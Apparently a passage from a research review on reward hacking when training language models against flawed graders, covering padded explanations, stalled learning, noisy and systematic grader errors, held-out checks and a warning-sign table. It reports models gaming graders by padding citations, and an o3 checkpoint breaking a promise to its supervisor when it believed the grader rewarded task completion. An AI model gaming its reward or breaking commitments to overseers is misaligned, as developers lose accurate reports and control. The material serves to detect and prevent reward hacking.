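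A good explanation cites the features that forced the decision. For example, if the rules block every email containing passwords, it is enough to say that the message is an email and contains passwords, and the sender's role is irrelevant. The true reward, faithfulness, is mainly the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cited features that matter) and recall (how much of a sufficient reason the explanation covers).

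They trained Qwen3-4B for 150 steps against various flawed graders while the exact grader scored every answer without affecting training. The policy's true faithfulness started at 0.731. The table shows it after training, with two figures where there were two runs.

| Grader | Selection error | Signed gap | True faithfulness after training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | – |
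| Checks only whether the cited features suffice | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 | Padding |
| Checks only recall | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 | Padding |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 | Stalled learning |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 | Dilution |
| Uses rules with one missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 | No harm |
| Language model reads the explanation | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 | No harm |

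Padding explanations with irrelevant features was the clearest case of reward hacking. The first flawed grader checks only whether the cited features are enough to force the decision, so citing almost everything nearly always passes. In the first run, the measured reward reached 0.940 on requests not used in training, while true faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. One explanation from late in training cited eight features, five of them irrelevant. The explanations still got slightly shorter, so a developer who watched only their length would have missed the padding.

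Learning stalled when the grader checked only whether the explanation named the right decision. Nearly every explanation did, so in 137 of the 150 steps all the answers in the group got the same reward and the policy learned nothing. The audit alone would not have distinguished this problem from padding, so Arunkumar and colleagues also recommend a short pilot run to see how often rewards tie.

With the noisy grader, the policy still got a signal at every step, but a poor one. The harmless graders often gave the wrong score but mostly ranked explanations correctly. At the start, the language-model judge overrated the policy's explanations, scoring them 0.884 when they deserved 0.731. The researchers informally expected the policy to exploit this judge, but in the single run with it, the audit found little selection error, and the policy ended level with those trained on the exact reward.

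They summarize the results with a formula:

loss of faithfulness ≈ β × selection error × share of steps without a tie.

The loss is relative to training with the exact grader, and β is 1.81 for optimistic graders and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first padding run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.21, close to the actual loss of 0.20. But the researchers fitted the formula after these runs, so the match is not a successful prediction.

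They recommend making a grader too strict when some bias is unavoidable, because optimistic graders did 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones by this formula. That ratio depends on adjusting for ties. The first padding grader and the noisy one had similar selection errors, and both lowered the policy's faithfulness by about 0.2 points. In these runs, they differed more clearly in the reward a developer would have seen, which was low for the noisy grader and nearly perfect for the padding grader.

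### What did not replicate

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment in different software with two models and eight configurations. The padding grader again reduced faithfulness in all ten runs, although the loss exceeded two standard errors in only seven. The losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original experiment. They tested several preregistered explanations, including numerical precision and the number of trainable weights, but none accounted for the difference. Optimistic graders again did more damage by the formula, but the ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 10. A developer therefore can't use the original values of β to predict losses elsewhere.

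Stalled learning can also be unsafe. In the replication, one stalled run lost 0.019 and another lost 0.094, about the same as the loss from padding, with the measured reward close to perfect.

This setting differs greatly from open factual writing because each request has a fixed list of features, whereas nobody can list every fact that belongs in a biography. The padded explanations mostly cited true features that didn't matter, so they resemble biographies padded with irrelevant facts more than biographies containing invented ones. The policies had about 4 billion parameters, and each grader had one deliberate flaw.

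The researchers also tested the models on real public access policies, where the model that had learned to pad got the highest overall score (0.779). It cited nearly everything, which raised its recall to 0.965 and outweighed its low precision. A developer who looks only at a combined score can miss padding even when the check is exact.

A developer can audit a reward for factual writing by having it rank answers of known quality, but no study appears to have established how much selection error such a reward can tolerate.

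### Whether imperfect graders matter

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on small Python problems and sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of answers. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within one point of the score from training with correct results, but the uncertainty range at the 20% rate runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

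The algebra helps explain this. Reversing a group's rewards turns each advantage *A* into −*A*. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is

(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A.

At a 20% error rate, training still pushes in the right direction with 60% of its original strength. The researchers redrew the errors each time the policy attempted a problem, so the errors had no pattern it could learn. They don't claim the result covers persistent blind spots. The policy's best score was 0.900 with real tests. When language models predicted the test results instead, its best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one.

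The effect of a grader's error rate also depends on the reward. The noisy grader in the access-rule experiment misread each of ten features 15% of the time, which corrupted about 80% of the explanations. Similarly, an all-or-nothing grader that wrongly rejected 2% of true claims at random would fail 64% of fifty-claim answers in which every claim was true.

Egashira and colleagues showed in arithmetic experiments that systematic errors can do much more harm. Two measurements helped predict the harm: how often the policy already produces the pattern that the grader wrongly rewards, and whether answers with that pattern are more or less accurate than average. When the grader rewarded a common pattern found in less accurate answers, training tended to collapse, while a rare pattern of this kind usually faded away. When the pattern went with more accurate answers, accuracy rose but levelled off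 too early. A developer worried that a grader favours exact dates could sample the starting policy's answers and check whether those with exact dates are right more or less often than the rest.

Real reward errors are not always harmful. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* examines wrong programs that an existing test suite accepts. Gupta and Joshi report that these programs raised the training reward by about 8 points but had essentially no effect on accuracy on separate tests.

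In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) suggest a reason for the conflicting results. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a grader that always accepted one wrong answer to each. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. If the grader accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, training cut that share to 2.5%. If it accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, the share ended at 16% on average, and far higher with a larger learning rate. All the problems use the same weights, so rejecting an answer on one problem makes it less likely on the others too. If the grader accepts the answer on every problem, there are no rejections to make it less likely. When each problem had its own copy of the model, the effect disappeared.

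Whether an error is shared across problems affects which errors a developer should fix first. The researchers compared two repairs that removed equal numbers of accepted errors. Removing an error shared across problems left the model 8 points more accurate than removing scattered errors, and 38 points more accurate at a higher learning rate. A factuality grader that accepts any confident year might therefore harm accuracy more than one that accepts a particular false date. But the model had only about 100,000 parameters and the researchers had planted the errors, so they offer the result only as a hypothesis about larger models.

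The studies' findings conflict less than their titles suggest, because they tested different kinds of error. Training can tolerate random noise in the reward, but that is little reason to trust a language-model judge, whose mistakes usually follow a pattern. Even a patterned mistake does little damage if the policy seldom triggers it or if training on other questions discourages the behavior that triggers it.

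### Comparing the reward with a separate check

Even a careful audit before training covers only answers that someone thought to write. Gupta and Joshi cite a reference-free grader that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. The developer therefore needs to repeat the audit on the policy's own answers as training changes them.

The simplest method is to set aside questions with known answers before training and never use them in the reward. At regular intervals, the developer has the policy answer these questions, scores its responses both with the grader and against the known answers, and plots the two scores together. The measured accuracy has a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points with 100 responses and up to 5 with 400, so a small sample can miss a slow decline.

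The check must use information the grader lacks, such as references, sources or careful human work. A panel of judges from other model families is useful for comparison, but it may share the grader's mistakes. The developer should also read some answers that the grader accepts and the check rejects, and group them by type of error.

The developer should keep a second set of questions to test the final checkpoint. Choosing the best of twenty checkpoints on one set of questions favours a checkpoint that happened to do well on them, so its score on that set will probably be too high.

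### When to stop

If the reward rises over several checks while accuracy stays flat or falls, the developer has good reason to stop training. The developer can then return to the checkpoint with the best accuracy on the separate questions and repair the grader before continuing. Frequent ties are another reason to pause, since the policy is learning little.

The checks are still needed when early training shows no problems, because both Su's exploit and the refusals that fooled the reasoning judges increased sharply only after several hundred steps.

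If a trustworthy check is impractical to use at every step, the developer can use it as the reward occasionally. Egashira and colleagues found that using the exact checker for one step in ten was mostly enough to prevent the early plateaus in accuracy, but preventing the collapse caused by the word "python" required it every second step. The models often kept the rewarded habit but learned to combine it with correct answers. A check used this way becomes part of the reward, so the developer needs a different one for the audit.

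Adding a monitor to the reward can also help, depending on the monitor's design. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that a basic monitor did not reduce hallucination in biography writing, but a better-designed one did.

### Whether the model sides with its grader

A policy can exploit a grader without representing it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, test whether a model does what it believes its grader rewards when users or developers want something else. They call this more specific behavior reward-seeking.

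The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, train two copies of a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a compact way of building lists in Python while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. Both copies then do the same programming tasks, and the result is

grader gap = use of the compact style when the grader is said to want it − use when users are said to want it.

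The documents have to describe a conflict between what the grader prefers and what users want. If they describe only the grader's preference, a model might adopt the style because it infers that users want it too.

The researchers tested the method on models trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, although a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The average gap was 86 points in a model trained to exploit its rewards and 33 in the original model.

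*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tested four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the grader gap grew during training, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the others.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

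| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

According to the documents, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite in each case. The late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often before reading any documents, so the change came mainly from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. Its honesty therefore seems to depend on what it expects a grader to reward. A test about falsifying reports gave a similar result.

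This is good evidence that training can make a model side with its grader. But the trend across checkpoints comes from a single training run of an old model, most of the tests involved programming, and the beliefs were invented. Højmark and colleagues recommend running such tests on checkpoints during training. For a factuality reward, the documents could describe a grader that rewards confident dates and users who prefer an honest "I don't know". Nobody appears to have tried this, and it would require training two extra copies of the model for each comparison.

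### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Check | What a clean result does not rule out |
|---|---|---|
| The grader prefers the worse of two answers | Measure selection error for each type of flaw | Flaws that nobody included in the probes |
| The grader's scores are too high on average | Compute the signed gap on answers of known quality | Errors in both directions that cancel out |
| The grader accepts the same kind of error on many questions | Group accepted errors by type | Isolated errors, or types that appear only later |
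| The reward rises while accuracy stays flat or falls | Score the policy's new answers against known answers | Errors on questions that have no known answer |
| Most answers to a question get the same reward | Count the groups with no difference in reward | A varied reward that favours the wrong answers |
| Answers suddenly contain more claims, citations or headings | Track these counts and read samples | Exploits that leave the format unchanged |
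| The policy almost always answers, or almost never does | Plot the share of questions it answers | Confident errors among the questions it answers |
| Behaviour depends on what the model believes its grader rewards | Train two copies on opposite beliefs and compare them | Exploitation by a policy that has no beliefs about its grader |
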